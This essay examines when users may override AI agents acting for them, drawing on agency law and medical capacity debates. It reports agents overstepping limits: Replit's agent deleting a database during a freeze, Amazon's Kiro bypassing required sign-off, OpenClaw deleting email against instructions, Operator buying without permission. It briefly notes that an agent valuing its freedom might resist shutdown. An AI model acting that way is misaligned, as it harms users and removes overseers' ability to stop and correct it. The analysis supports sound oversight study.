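# When AI agents should be overridden while acting for users

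## What it means to override an agent that acts for someone

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task for someone by taking actions with outside effects, such as sending messages, deleting files or making payments. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, usually the user who typed the request. The mandate is what the principal has authorised the agent to do, including its purpose, its limits and how long it lasts. Overriding the agent means replacing its choice with another, whether by refusing a single payment or by cutting off its access to the bank account.

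Anyone who hires a broker or a lawyer hands over some authority and hopes for good conduct. But the agent may have its own motives and may withhold information, which economists call the principal-agent problem. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think that most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but can still go wrong if their designers gave them an imperfect objective.

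A more ordinary problem is that instructions are short. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that a user who asks an agent to fix a piece of code gives it the authority to do the job and considerable discretion over how to do it. The agent interprets the request, plans the steps, chooses the actions and decides what to report. So a mandate always has gaps, and a principal who spelled out every step to close them would save little work by delegating.

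Agents already do a lot between the points where a user is involved. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 incidents from two public repositories, involving agents that write and run code, operate user interfaces or pay with stored credentials. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a required two-person sign-off and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, affecting people who had never dealt with the agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a user can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent completes between points of user involvement, which someone sets at deployment.

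*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, treats an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. It names five roles for the user, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can take over the agent's work at any moment. A consultant can pause the agent and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. Many systems also have approval steps, where the agent must wait for permission before acting.

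### The forms of override

The table orders the forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the principal does | What it leaves undone or half done |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks what the agent is about to do, or why | The choice stays with the agent, and the action may go ahead before the answer arrives |
| Veto | Refuses one action | The rest of the plan stands, and the agent may try another route to the same end |
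| Correction | Changes the instruction or the action and lets the agent continue | Steps taken under the old instruction stay in place |
| Pause | Suspends the work | A sequence may hang in the middle while outside deadlines keep running |
| Stop | Ends the task | The goal goes unmet, and earlier actions keep having effects |
| Withdrawal of authority | Revokes the agent's access or its mandate | Past actions stand, and other work that relied on the same access fails |

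A query is a borderline case because it replaces nothing by itself. It works as an override only if the system holds the action until the principal has read the answer.

Reviewers can often veto or correct an agent's action from the same screen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes LangChain software that lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each action the agent proposes. Editing an action before it happens is easier than correcting an agent halfway through a job, because by then the earlier steps have already changed something.

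In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how hard it is for agents to adjust when a user corrects them partway through a task. They gave agents incomplete or mistaken requests for 165 tasks on working copies of websites, such as a shop, a forum and a map. About 60% of the way through, they sent a message that added a requirement, fixed an error or dropped a detail. When the message added a requirement, the best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within thirty further actions, and the weakest completed about 23%. When the message fixed an error, most models that never received it scored near zero, so the corrections clearly helped. But the comparison runs had only the faulty first request, so the scores do not separate the difficulty of being corrected from the difficulty of the tasks. All six models date from 2025 or earlier,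 and newer ones may do better.

The difficulty in pausing or stopping an agent is what to do about work already under way. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and noted that designers must still choose whether a stop button makes the agent abort at once, finish its current step, or roll back what it has just done. If the agent has moved half the files in a folder, each choice leaves the folder in a different state. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how institutions halt running systems, adds that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. Someone has to close each of these separately.

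Stopping an agent and reversing its effects are therefore different interventions. Casper and colleagues assign the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which may be the business that deployed it or the underlying platform. The principal may be able to stop the agent but unable to undo what it has done.

Withdrawing an agent's authority is the strongest form of override because, as Perez explains, the language model at the agent's core only produces text. When the model requests an email, a separate program that holds the account sends it. Revoking that program's credentials stops the emails regardless of what the model produces. If the agent works through several services, however, closing one account can leave the activity running through another.

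### Whether it is wrong, whether stopping helps, and who may stop it

People who argue about a particular override often fail to separate three questions. The first is whether the agent's action is wrong, meaning that it falls outside the mandate or defeats the mandate's purpose. The second is whether stopping the action would lead to a better outcome. The third is who has standing to intervene.

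Stopping a wrong action doesn't always help. By the time the Replit founder learned of the deletion, it was already complete. In other cases, stopping the action does damage. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat and pressure in check and an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that the operators feared. A milder example in software is a transfer of records, where cancelling halfway may be worse than letting a slightly faulty transfer finish and repairing it.

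Standing comes apart from both of the other questions. Perez imagines an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person in the house is a child with no account on the system. The action is wrong and a stop would help, but the one person who could act has none of the permissions that a stop requires. He also reports a real case of the opposite kind, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. That agent accepted an override from someone with no standing whatever. (Perez's own term for the entitlement to stop a system is "interruption authority"; he keeps "epistemic standing" for the matter of whose knowledge counts.)

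Keeping the questions apart also helps to identify what went wrong when nobody intervened. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the obstacle for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, in that no one had clear authority to act. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical. The 80% figure does not measure how often people stop AI systems overall, because a database of harms will rarely contain cases in which someone stepped in early enough to prevent any harm.

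### False stops and missed stops

An override can err by halting an action that was right (a false stop) or by failing to halt one that was wrong (a missed stop).

The emergency button on an escalator, Perez's simplest case, shows both errors, since making the button more conspicuous makes both rescues and pranks more likely. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Transit officials in Washington had once worried about the other error. They avoided publicising their buttons because they feared pranksters would press them and throw riders off balance, and they ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone.

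Anyone deciding whether to override an agent must judge its action on imperfect evidence, such as an unfamiliar payee, an odd amount, or a step that was not in the plan. Right actions often show these signs too. Stepping in at the faintest sign will therefore stop nearly every wrong action but also many right ones, while waiting for strong evidence will stop fewer of both. As long as the evidence stays the same, changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Better evidence can reduce both, as when the principal looks at the payee's name and recognises her plumber.

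More requests for approval tend to help users stop actions they don't want, at the expense of delay, but this trade-off can fail. Casper and colleagues cite warnings from Anthropic and Perplexity, two companies that build agents, about approval fatigue, in which users who see too many confirmation requests begin to approve them without reading. Past some point, more requests may lead users to miss more of the actions they should stop, while also adding delay.

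Agents make both kinds of error themselves when they judge whether to ask and when to finish. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 posts on the discussion site Reddit and extracted 6,623 reports of agents failing the people who had delegated to them. In 4.2% of the reports, the agent had taken a consequential step without asking. In 1.2% it had asked when it should have kept working, and in 4.5% it had quit before the task was done. These figures don't show that agents ask too little more often than they ask too much, because people post about disasters more readily than about pointless prompts. When the same researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, they found no relation between how often Reddit users reported a failure and how many survey participants had experienced it.

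In the same survey, the failures that participants rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These ratings are perceptions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. If the perceptions are accurate, people will most often fail to stop an agent when the harm is greatest.

### Three cases and four views

Suppose that Ana has asked an agent to arrange a trip and keep her payments in order, and has given it access to her email and her bank account. One evening it is about to do three things:

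- (a) make a hotel booking that she can cancel for a full refund;
- (b) send $4,000 to a payee she has never paid before, by a transfer that no one can reverse;
- (c) pay $4,000 in tax, due at midnight, which the tax office will refund if the payment turns out to be a mistake.

The three actions differ in their stakes, though these facts don't settle whether any of them is wrong. The stakes include both how much Ana loses if an action is wrong, counting how hard it is to undo, and how much she loses if the action is right but is stopped. A mistaken booking loses her a few minutes, and mistakenly stopping the booking probably does too. A wrong transfer loses her the whole $4,000, while stopping a right one probably means a day's delay. With the tax payment, stopping a right one is worse than making a wrong one, because she can recover the money but not the deadline. She is therefore harmed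 if the agent waits for an approval while she sleeps.

Much practical advice considers only one side of the decision to interrupt an agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, tells designers to consider how reversible the action is, how far its effects reach, how confident the agent is, what the action costs and whether it is new. None of these factors measures the harm from waiting. Reversibility alone does not distinguish (a) from (c).

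There are at least four views on cases like Ana's. On the simplest, she may stop any of the three at any time without giving a reason. On a stakes-sensitive view, she needs less reason to intervene when she has more to lose, so a slight doubt could justify holding the transfer but not the booking. A third view has her set limits in advance, such as requiring her approval for every new payee, and leave the agent free to act within them. The fourth concerns overrides that are themselves mistakes. If Ana cancels the tax payment because she has confused it with one she made last month, the agent may tell her so before it complies, and on bolder versions of this view it may also delay briefly.

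## The view that the user may override at any time and for any reason

The simplest answer is that Ana may cancel the booking, the transfer or the tax payment whenever she likes, however sensible each may be. Her agent can move her money only because she lets it, and she did not give up the decision by doing so. She needn't explain why she is cancelling, just as someone who lends a neighbour a house key needn't explain why they want it back.

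A human broker whose client dismisses him partway through a sale may have a fair claim to payment, because he loses a commission he has half earned. An AI agent doesn't earn a commission. The business that supplies it may have a claim to a subscription fee, but the user can pay that fee and still stop the agent.

If Ana needed a good reason to override the agent, someone would have to judge whether her reason was good enough, and late in the evening only the agent could do that. An agent that could reject its principal's reasons would have the final say over her money, an authority she never gave it. It would also judge badly. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Deborah DeMott to make the point that only the principal can assess how best to further her own interests. Ana may have quarrelled with the friend she was going to visit, which the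 agent has no way of knowing and she may not care to explain.

The view is also easy to apply, since nobody has to estimate how likely an action is to be wrong or how much is at stake.

### The law of agency behind it

Where the agent is human, much of this is settled law. The standard summary for the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 1.01 defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another will act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents. An official comment explains that the principal must remain able throughout the relationship to assess the agent's performance, give him instructions and end the relationship by revoking his authority, so the power to override is part of what makes someone a principal.

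Section 2.02 deals with how much the agent may do in the meantime. He has actual authority for an act if, when he acts, he sincerely and reasonably believes that the principal's words or conduct express or imply her consent to it. Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, a teaching text, gives the example of a brake repair. A customer who asks for the repair need not expressly authorise the use of a half-inch socket or the direction in which to turn it, but she hasn't authorised anyone to open a laboratory for new braking technology.

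Desai and Riedl work through a closer case. At three in the afternoon, a manager hands an assistant a document, says it is urgent and must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone. The assistant could send it for $75 by the postal service or $100 by UPS, but pays $150 for FedEx. Because the document was urgent and the manager set no price limit, the assistant probably had the authority to choose FedEx. The manager may dislike the bill but has to reimburse the assistant.

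An override has legal force because an agent's authority depends on what he can reasonably believe his principal wants when he acts. A human agent working for Ana may reasonably believe that she wants the hotel booked until he reads her message cancelling it. After that, he no longer has authority to book it, even if she gives no reason.

An agent's authority can end even without a message from the principal. Under section 3.09 in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, it ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer assent. If Ana were asleep and her bank warned that the new payee's account belonged to a known fraudster, a human agent would have to hold the $4,000 transfer.

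Two duties support the principal's control. Section 8.09 requires the agent to obey all lawful instructions and to stay within his authority. Ana therefore cannot require anyone to carry on with a fraud, but an instruction to stop will seldom call for anything illegal. Section 8.11 requires the agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to have. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) connects this duty with the familiar problem that agents know more than their principals about the work. The duty matters for overrides because a principal who does not know about an action cannot stop it.

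Finally, section 3.10 lets the principal end the agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. A broker whose client has promised him six months loses his authority on the day she revokes it, though she may owe him damages for breaking the promise. *By Terms Of Original Agreement*, a textbook chapter on the site Chest of Books, distinguishes the power to end an agency from the right to end it, which depends on the contract. The distinction hardly matters with an AI agent, because Ana has promised the software nothing. The chapter adds that the principal must notify the agent and that the notice usually is the revocation, so a principal who has changed her mind but told no one has not yet revoked the agent's authority.

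### What revocation cannot undo

Revocation affects only what the agent hasn't yet done. If an agent books a non-refundable room within his authority at nine o'clock and the principal revokes that authority at ten, she still owes for the room. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion and later regrets it is also bound, as long as the agent acted reasonably. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that one purpose of agency law is to keep people from escaping the consequences of their choices by acting through agents. Desai and Riedl write that otherwise principals could keep the bargains that turned out well and disown the rest, and third parties could never rely on an agent.

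Third parties can sometimes hold a principal to acts she never authorised. *Apparent Authority* (Open Casebook, 2024) explains that, under section 2.03, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes he may act for the principal and can trace that belief to something she said or did. Because the test depends on the third party's belief, a private message to the agent doesn't end this authority. If a hotel has taken bookings from her assistant for years, she should also tell the hotel when she withdraws his authority.

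But an agent cannot create apparent authority alone. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, requires some representation or action by the supposed principal. The other party must also have reasonably relied on it and been harmed as a result.

A user who gives software her login and card details has arguably taken an action of this kind. The hotel sees a valid account and a valid card, and it cannot tell that she typed "stop" into a chat window a minute earlier. In the closest case that Desai and Riedl discuss, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for information from one of its agents or representatives. But Air Canada is a business that had offered the chatbot to the public, so the decision does not settle what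 a consumer owes when her own agent overspends.

A few powers can't be revoked. If a borrower authorizes a lender to sell her car if she fails to repay, she can't withdraw that authority the week before the payment is due. Lawyers call this a power given as security, and it is irrevocable because the lender holds it for his own protection. He isn't acting on her behalf, so the exception does little to weaken the idea that an agent serves only as long as the principal wishes. Software that debits Ana's account to repay her lender would likewise be working for the lender, even if it were part of her banking app. A principal can also sign a document that keeps an agent's authority in force after she loses mental capacity, which puts her in a position closer to that of a patient with a surrogate.

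### Where the law fits AI agents badly

The law fits AI agents best on the question of what a vague instruction authorises. Kolt considers an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which website it may use, what kinds of deal it may make or how it may market its goods, so it has to fill the gaps, as a human agent would. Kolt expects users and AI agents to settle what the agent may do as people do, through interpretation and further exchanges. An agent that is uncertain about the user's goals is more likely to ask, which should bring its understanding of the instruction closer to the user's.

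Agency law fits AI agents much less well on enforcement. A lawyer knows that he may have to pay damages or lose his licence if he ignores a client's instruction to stop. As Kolt points out, AI agents do not by default value money, freedom or reputation, so these threats give them no reason to obey. Designing them to care about their own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent, and an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. AI agents also often fail because they lack the competence for a task, which penalties cannot fix.

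The view that users may override at will faces a serious difficulty when the agent is software. A human agent who carries on after his principal revokes his authority does so at his own expense, which usually gives him enough reason to stop. Software doesn't bear that expense, so the user needs a mechanism that works even if the agent ignores her.

Desai and Riedl agree that penalties have no effect on software. They add that agency in law begins with consent on both sides, which a program cannot give. They would use agency law to identify harms and engineering to prevent them. The programs that receive an AI agent's requests, through interfaces called APIs, can refuse them. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to acquire works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' automatic pricing has pushed up to $24 million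 (a book about flies did reach that price on Amazon in 2011). It tries to buy the book, the card company declines the payment, and the agent reports that it has failed. For smaller sums, a bank alert may let the user stop a purchase, and she can dispute the charge afterwards.

These safeguards give the bank a second override, and they are good at catching absurd purchases. They would probably be little help with Ana's $4,000 transfer. She has the money, so a limit might not block the transfer, and nobody can reverse it once it has gone through.

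There is some disagreement about how well people can supervise AI agents. Kolt expects them to be costly to monitor, especially if they work faster and on a larger scale than any person could. He also finds it unclear what it would mean for an AI agent to "know" a fact that it ought to disclose. Desai and Riedl are more hopeful, because developers can require software to report to its user and can limit its ability to disobey. Both positions seem partly right, since a program that sits between the model and the bank can record every payment request, but an account of why the model made the request is harder to trust. Desai and Riedl warn that a model's explanation may not match how it arrived at the action, and that simply receiving one may falsely reassure users.

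Another difficulty is the premise that the agent's authority comes wholly from the user. Desai and Riedl examine the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, which ranked the platform's instructions first, the product developer's second and the user's third. In one example from the rules, a shop's AI assistant follows the developer's instruction to steer customers away from competitors' products. Desai and Riedl argue that an AI agent of this kind would legally be the agent of the company that deployed it. They want developers to train agents to be loyal to the user and to avoid such conflicts of interest.

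If Ana's "stop" reaches the model as an ordinary message, it ranks third, like any other user instruction. That doesn't mean developers may block it, and there are good reasons to rank some of their instructions above hers, such as one not to produce defamatory material. But the case for overriding at will depends on the agent answering to the user, and a company can sell her an agent that only partly does.

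### When the stop fails or comes too late

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Kolt quotes, worried about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene before the action is complete. He concluded that we had better be quite sure the purpose we put into such a machine is the one we really want.

Agents have already disobeyed their users. Desai and Riedl cite a February 2026 *PCMag* report about a security researcher at Meta's Superintelligence Lab. She was using OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, and it ignored her instructions about archiving her email and deleted messages. The Replit agent deleted the founder's database during a freeze on changes. Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens, but in both the agent violated a restriction that was already in place.

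A human agent who ignored such an instruction would breach section 8.09, and the principal could sue him. A user whose AI agent ignores her can at most turn to the supplier, and Desai and Riedl expect suppliers' terms of service to disclaim any guarantee that the agent will work perfectly.

The outside programs they rely on may also be of little help with deletions. An email service will normally delete a message when software with access to the account requests it. On the user's own computer, there may be no outside program at all. OpenClaw can enter commands in the computer's terminal and do anything the user could do there, including delete files.

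Sometimes the user has no chance to object before the agent acts. In February 2025 a *Washington Post* reporter found that OpenAI's Operator agent had bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including delivery, without consulting him, although OpenAI had designed it to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action. The reporter learned of the purchase from a credit card notification, which Desai and Riedl think came early enough for him to cancel the order or dispute the charge. The loss was trivial, but if the agent had made an irreversible transfer, a notification afterwards would have been useless.

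A user may also stop one agent without knowing that others are still running. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could create further agents to help with its task. Kolt cites researchers who warn that preventing further harm may then require intervening on each of those agents too.

A defender of the view can accept all of these cases, since the users were entitled to give the instructions that their agents ignored. But she should then demand more than a stop button. For the right to override to be worth having, the stop has to work without the model's cooperation, for instance by cutting off the agent's credentials, and the user has to hear about actions in time to prevent them. Desai and Riedl propose that agents explain how they understood the request before taking any irreversible step. In the case of the urgent document, the manager would learn that the assistant was about to pay $150 because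 no one had mentioned a price limit, and could answer that UPS would do.

Explaining an action in advance helps the user override the agent only if the agent waits for her answer. If it explains a payment and then pays at once, she has no chance to stop it. But if it waits before every step, she might as well do the job herself. So even someone who thinks users never need a reason to override must decide which actions should wait, and the obvious ones to start with are those that nobody can undo.

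### When using the right is a mistake

On this view, Ana may stop her agent from making the tax payment even if that is a mistake, and she bears the consequences of missing the deadline. A client may likewise dismiss a good lawyer on the morning of the trial.

Defenders of this view will answer that a right to decide includes a right to decide badly, and that the view isn't meant as advice. This is a good argument against an agent that refuses to obey, though an agent that points out the user's mistake and then complies leaves that right intact. The argument is less useful to people who design agents, because they have to decide which actions trigger an alert, how long a payment waits and what happens if the user doesn't reply. The user's right to stop anything doesn't settle these questions, since it is compatible both with an agent that asks about every click and with one that reports once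 a week.

This view also offers no guidance when the user has given no instruction. Suppose that at ten to midnight Ana is asleep and has neither approved the tax payment nor cancelled it. Her right to override doesn't determine whether the agent should pay. Agency law is more useful here, because it would require a human agent to work out what she would reasonably want. He would conclude that she wants her taxes paid on time, and pay them. If the decision were about the transfer to an unknown payee, he might well wait until morning to ask her.

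## The view that the bar should move with the stakes, as argued in medicine

A human agent who pays Ana's tax while she sleeps, but holds the transfer until morning, is asking for more certainty where a mistake would harm her more. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued for some forty years about whether a similar rule should apply to patients, so that a patient with more to lose from a decision must meet a higher standard to make it herself.

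### When a patient's decision binds her doctors

Decision-making capacity, which many writers call competence, consists of the abilities a patient needs for her decision about treatment to bind others. The law in many Western countries presumes that adults have it, so doctors need a reason to doubt it. *Decision-Making Capacity*, Hawkins and Charland's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four abilities that nearly all theorists require. The patient must be able to express a choice, understand the basic facts, appreciate that those facts apply to her, and reason with them, for instance by weighing risks against benefits.

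Appreciation is the least obvious of these. The entry describes an elderly woman with dementia whose surgeons wanted to amputate her gangrenous feet. She could repeat their warning that she might die, but kept talking about what she would do once her feet had healed. She understood the warning but did not believe it applied to her, so she may have lacked the capacity to refuse the operation.

Doctors assess capacity separately for each decision, because someone with moderate dementia may be able to choose a painkiller but not to weigh up major surgery. All four abilities come in degrees, but someone must make the final decision, so the verdict on capacity has to be yes or no. That requires setting a bar for how much ability is enough.

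A patient above the bar can refuse treatment even if her doctors think she is being foolish. She may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, or choose to die rather than stay on dialysis. If she falls below the bar, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her and can authorise the treatment she is refusing. Her wishes still matter, and forcing treatment on her may fail or damage her trust in the doctors. This could affect many people, since a meta-analysis cited in *Ditching decision-making capacity* (Fogal and Schwan, 2023) found incapacity in 2.8% of healthy elderly adults, 26% of medical inpatients and 44% of nursing home residents.

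### The sliding scale

On the sliding-scale view, a patient making a riskier choice must meet a higher standard of decision-making capacity. *Risk and Capacity* (Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin, 2023) traces the idea to a US presidential commission, which suggested in 1982 that patients may need less ability when little is at stake. A few years later the bioethicist James Drane proposed three tiers, on the principle that "the greater the risk, the stricter the standard". In the lowest tier, a patient offered a low-risk treatment that would keep her alive need only be aware of her situation. In the strictest, a patient making a dangerous choice that goes against standard practice must understand and appreciate what it implies.

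Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had worked on the commission's report, argued for the scale in a 1986 article and then in an influential book. They point out that two people with the same level of understanding may face very different harms if they choose badly, from almost nothing to death. They argue that doctors assess capacity because they want both to respect patients' freedom and to protect people who can't look after their own interests. If only freedom mattered, doctors would obey every patient who could state a wish. The bar is a compromise between these two aims, and a compromise that suits a trivial choice may protect a patient far too little when her life is at risk.

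Fogal and Schwan, critics of the scale, compare two choices. In the low-risk case, a patient chooses between a slightly weaker painkiller with no side effects and a slightly stronger one that may cause nausea. In the high-risk case, she chooses between a treatment that would prolong her life but involve a lot of suffering and a more comfortable one that would shorten it. If she is mildly confused but understands that one of the pills might make her sick, she can choose her painkiller, but the same level of understanding may not be enough for the high-risk choice.

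A patient's abilities don't shrink when the risk grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a cookery student whose omelettes succeed nine times out of ten. A one-in-ten chance of failure is fine at breakfast but worrying if a place at chef school depends on it, though the student's skill is the same both times. Raising the bar seems to protect the patient from the result of a failure, but it doesn't measure her ability any better.

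Clinicians seem to work this way. In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a 2022 interview study of psychiatrists called in to assess patients, several described adjusting the threshold for capacity according to the risk. In one case, a first assessor judged that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she did have capacity. The lower risk seems to have contributed to the different finding, though other support may also have helped.

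A slim majority of the literature also favours the scale. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that took a position. Of these, 22 supported moving the bar itself, 12 supported varying only the required evidence, and 7 supported neither. Several authors appear more than once, so these are not 41 independent opinions. Berens and Kim also found that most of the arguments in favour rely on the scale's intuitive appeal and practical merits.

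### The mistakes that each kind of bar produces

The same two researchers, Kim and Berens, later made a more detailed case for the scale in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (2023). They picture abilities on a line from 0 (a coma) to 100 (perfect). Whether a person has capacity is obvious near either end but uncertain in a zone in the middle. They place a fixed bar at the midpoint because it takes no account of risk. A moving bar sits lower for low-risk decisions and higher for high-risk ones.

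Because low-risk decisions are much more common, Kim and Berens infer that a fixed bar more often takes a decision away from someone who has capacity, while a moving bar more often leaves a decision with someone who lacks it. The pattern reverses for high-risk decisions.

Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that patients in a hospital face 900 low-risk decisions and 100 high-risk ones. The fixed bar is at 50, and the moving bar is at 35 for low risk and 65 for high risk. In each group, 10% of patients score between 35 and 50 and another 10% between 50 and 65, and half of the patients in each band really have capacity. The two bars then give different verdicts on 100 patients, and each is wrong about 50 of them:

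| Mistake | Fixed bar | Moving bar |
|---|---|---|
| A patient with capacity loses the decision | 45, all low-risk | 5, all high-risk |
| A patient without capacity keeps the decision | 5, all high-risk | 45, all low-risk |

Most mistakes under the moving bar do little harm. For example, a confused patient who picks the wrong painkiller may only feel sick for an afternoon. Under the fixed bar, 45 people lose a harmless choice they could have made, and 5 people are left with grave choices they are not fit to make. This is a good answer to the complaint that the moving bar is paternalistic, because the fixed bar interferes with more people who have capacity.

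But the number of mistakes doesn't measure how bad each one is. The 5 patients wrongly overruled under the moving bar lose the decisions people care about most, such as whether to stay on dialysis. Someone who thinks this is far worse than losing a choice of painkiller could still prefer the fixed bar.

The result also depends on including all the low-risk decisions, which psychiatrists seldom assess. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* said that colleagues tend to call when the stakes are far higher. Among patients who are formally assessed, then, a moving bar might well overrule more people who have capacity. Defenders can reply that nobody assesses the choice of a painkiller because so little depends on it, and that this is already a low bar for low risk. Govert den Hartogh, whom Berens and Kim quote, argues that the alternative, examining every patient's capacity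 whether or not anyone doubted it, would be extremely paternalistic.

### Fit to accept but unfit to refuse

Critics most often object that the scale can make one patient fit to accept a treatment but unfit to refuse it. If she has a dangerous illness and the treatment is safe, refusing is much riskier than accepting, so she might meet the bar for accepting but not the higher bar for refusing. Mark Wicclair finds this odd, because a patient has to understand and compare both options whichever one she chooses. It is also somewhat dishonest to ask for her decision if the doctors will only accept a yes.

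Defenders disagree about how to reply. Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry as an implication of their view. Brock adds that accepting and refusing treatment involve different reasoning because they lead to different conclusions, so a patient could be capable of one and not the other. This seems to me a weak defence against Wicclair's point if both lines of reasoning draw on the same comparison.

 

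Den Hartogh's answer is better. A refusal gives doctors a reason to check the patient's capacity, and consent often doesn't. If they check and find that she lacks capacity, that finding applies to her consent as well. She may get the same treatment either way, but after the finding, a surrogate authorizes it instead of her. The bar can still rise with the stakes of the whole choice, as long as it is the same for consent and refusal.

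English law reaches a similar result in a different way. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a patient must be able to understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or the other. Shipsides and colleagues point out that she must understand the same information whether she wants to accept or refuse treatment, so the test is the same for both choices.

### Who decides what counts as harm

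Elyn Saks, a legal scholar, objects that someone has to decide what the harm is before anyone can raise the bar to prevent it. If the assessor decides, a patient with unusual values will face a harder test than one who agrees with her doctor. Wicclair similarly argues that the promise never to overrule a patient who has capacity is empty if doctors can find that she lacks capacity because they dislike the risk.

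Brock replies that this objection would hold only if risk were the whole test. To override a patient's refusal, doctors must still show that her understanding or reasoning falls short. Buchanan and Brock add that recommended treatments usually serve patients' interests, so a refusal is a fair reason to look more closely, though the patient may be able to explain it.

These replies work well for a patient who refuses a safe cure and can't explain why, but less well for the dialysis patient, who may regard more years of treatment as the greater harm. Saks later accepted that the standard could vary somewhat with risk for extremely consequential decisions, but she still worried that a variable standard makes the evaluator the judge of whether a decision is good.

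### Whether risk can set the bar

Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker think the whole idea is confused, and they argued this again in *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (2022). They argue that there is no rational way to use the level of risk to set how difficult a decision the patient must be able to handle. A one-in-ten chance of death, for instance, doesn't correspond to any particular level of understanding.

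Defenders of a moving bar rarely give numbers. *Neuroethics and treatment without consent*, a 2025 article, notes that Paul Appelbaum's group, which developed the leading capacity test, avoided setting a pass mark because the level required depends on how serious the consequences are. Den Hartogh replies that people who want a fixed bar must also say where it goes and why, and that they have no plausible answer. This leaves the problem unsolved for both sides. Defenders can also fall back on the more modest claim that the bar for refusing life-saving treatment should be higher than the bar for choosing a painkiller, which doesn't need a formula for converting risk into required ability.

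Other critics would let the bar move, but only with the complexity of the decision. In *Complexity, not Severity*, Mellgard and Gligorov point out that a decision's complexity often doesn't match the severity of its consequences. Whether to have an appendix removed may be easy to understand precisely because it is a matter of life and death. Choosing between two chemotherapies with similar side effects and limited benefits is much harder, even if refusing both would have no severe consequences. Mellgard and Gligorov would judge complexity by the particular patient's deficits, so that doctors assess her abilities and not their own view of the risk.

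Shipsides and colleagues show how risk can affect capacity indirectly, by making a decision more complex. They imagine two people recovering from head injuries who want to make the same kind of risky investment. One would invest a tiny part of his savings and the other nearly all of them. The second has to understand what his future care will cost and how he would pay for it if he lost the money. He may therefore lack the capacity to decide while the first has it, even if their abilities are identical and the legal standard is the same.

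This works only when the more serious decision is also the more complicated one, and the appendix example shows that this is not always the case. Mellgard and Gligorov would accept that result. Anyone who wants extra protection for serious but simple choices needs to justify it by the risk itself.

### A higher standard or more evidence

Many critics of the sliding scale keep the standard fixed but, when a mistake would be serious, ask for stronger evidence that the patient meets it.

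Suppose the standard is 50 on the line from 0 to 100, and a patient scores 55 on a test that could be off by ten points either way. She probably meets the standard, and that is enough certainty to let her choose a painkiller. If she is refusing life-saving treatment, the assessor might test her again after a night's sleep. If better testing confirms that her true score is 55, she is allowed to refuse, whereas a sliding scale that sets the bar at 65 for this decision would not allow it even if the score were certain.

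Berens and Kim found that nobody in their review attacked this version, and that some authors doubted whether it differs from the sliding scale in practice. It probably often doesn't, because assessments are uncertain. Mellgard and Gligorov cite a study in which physicians' judgments of capacity agreed 98% of the time for healthy people but only 56% for patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. When the evidence is that poor, requiring more certainty will exclude many of the same people as requiring more ability. The two versions differ in practice when the assessor knows the patient's abilities well.

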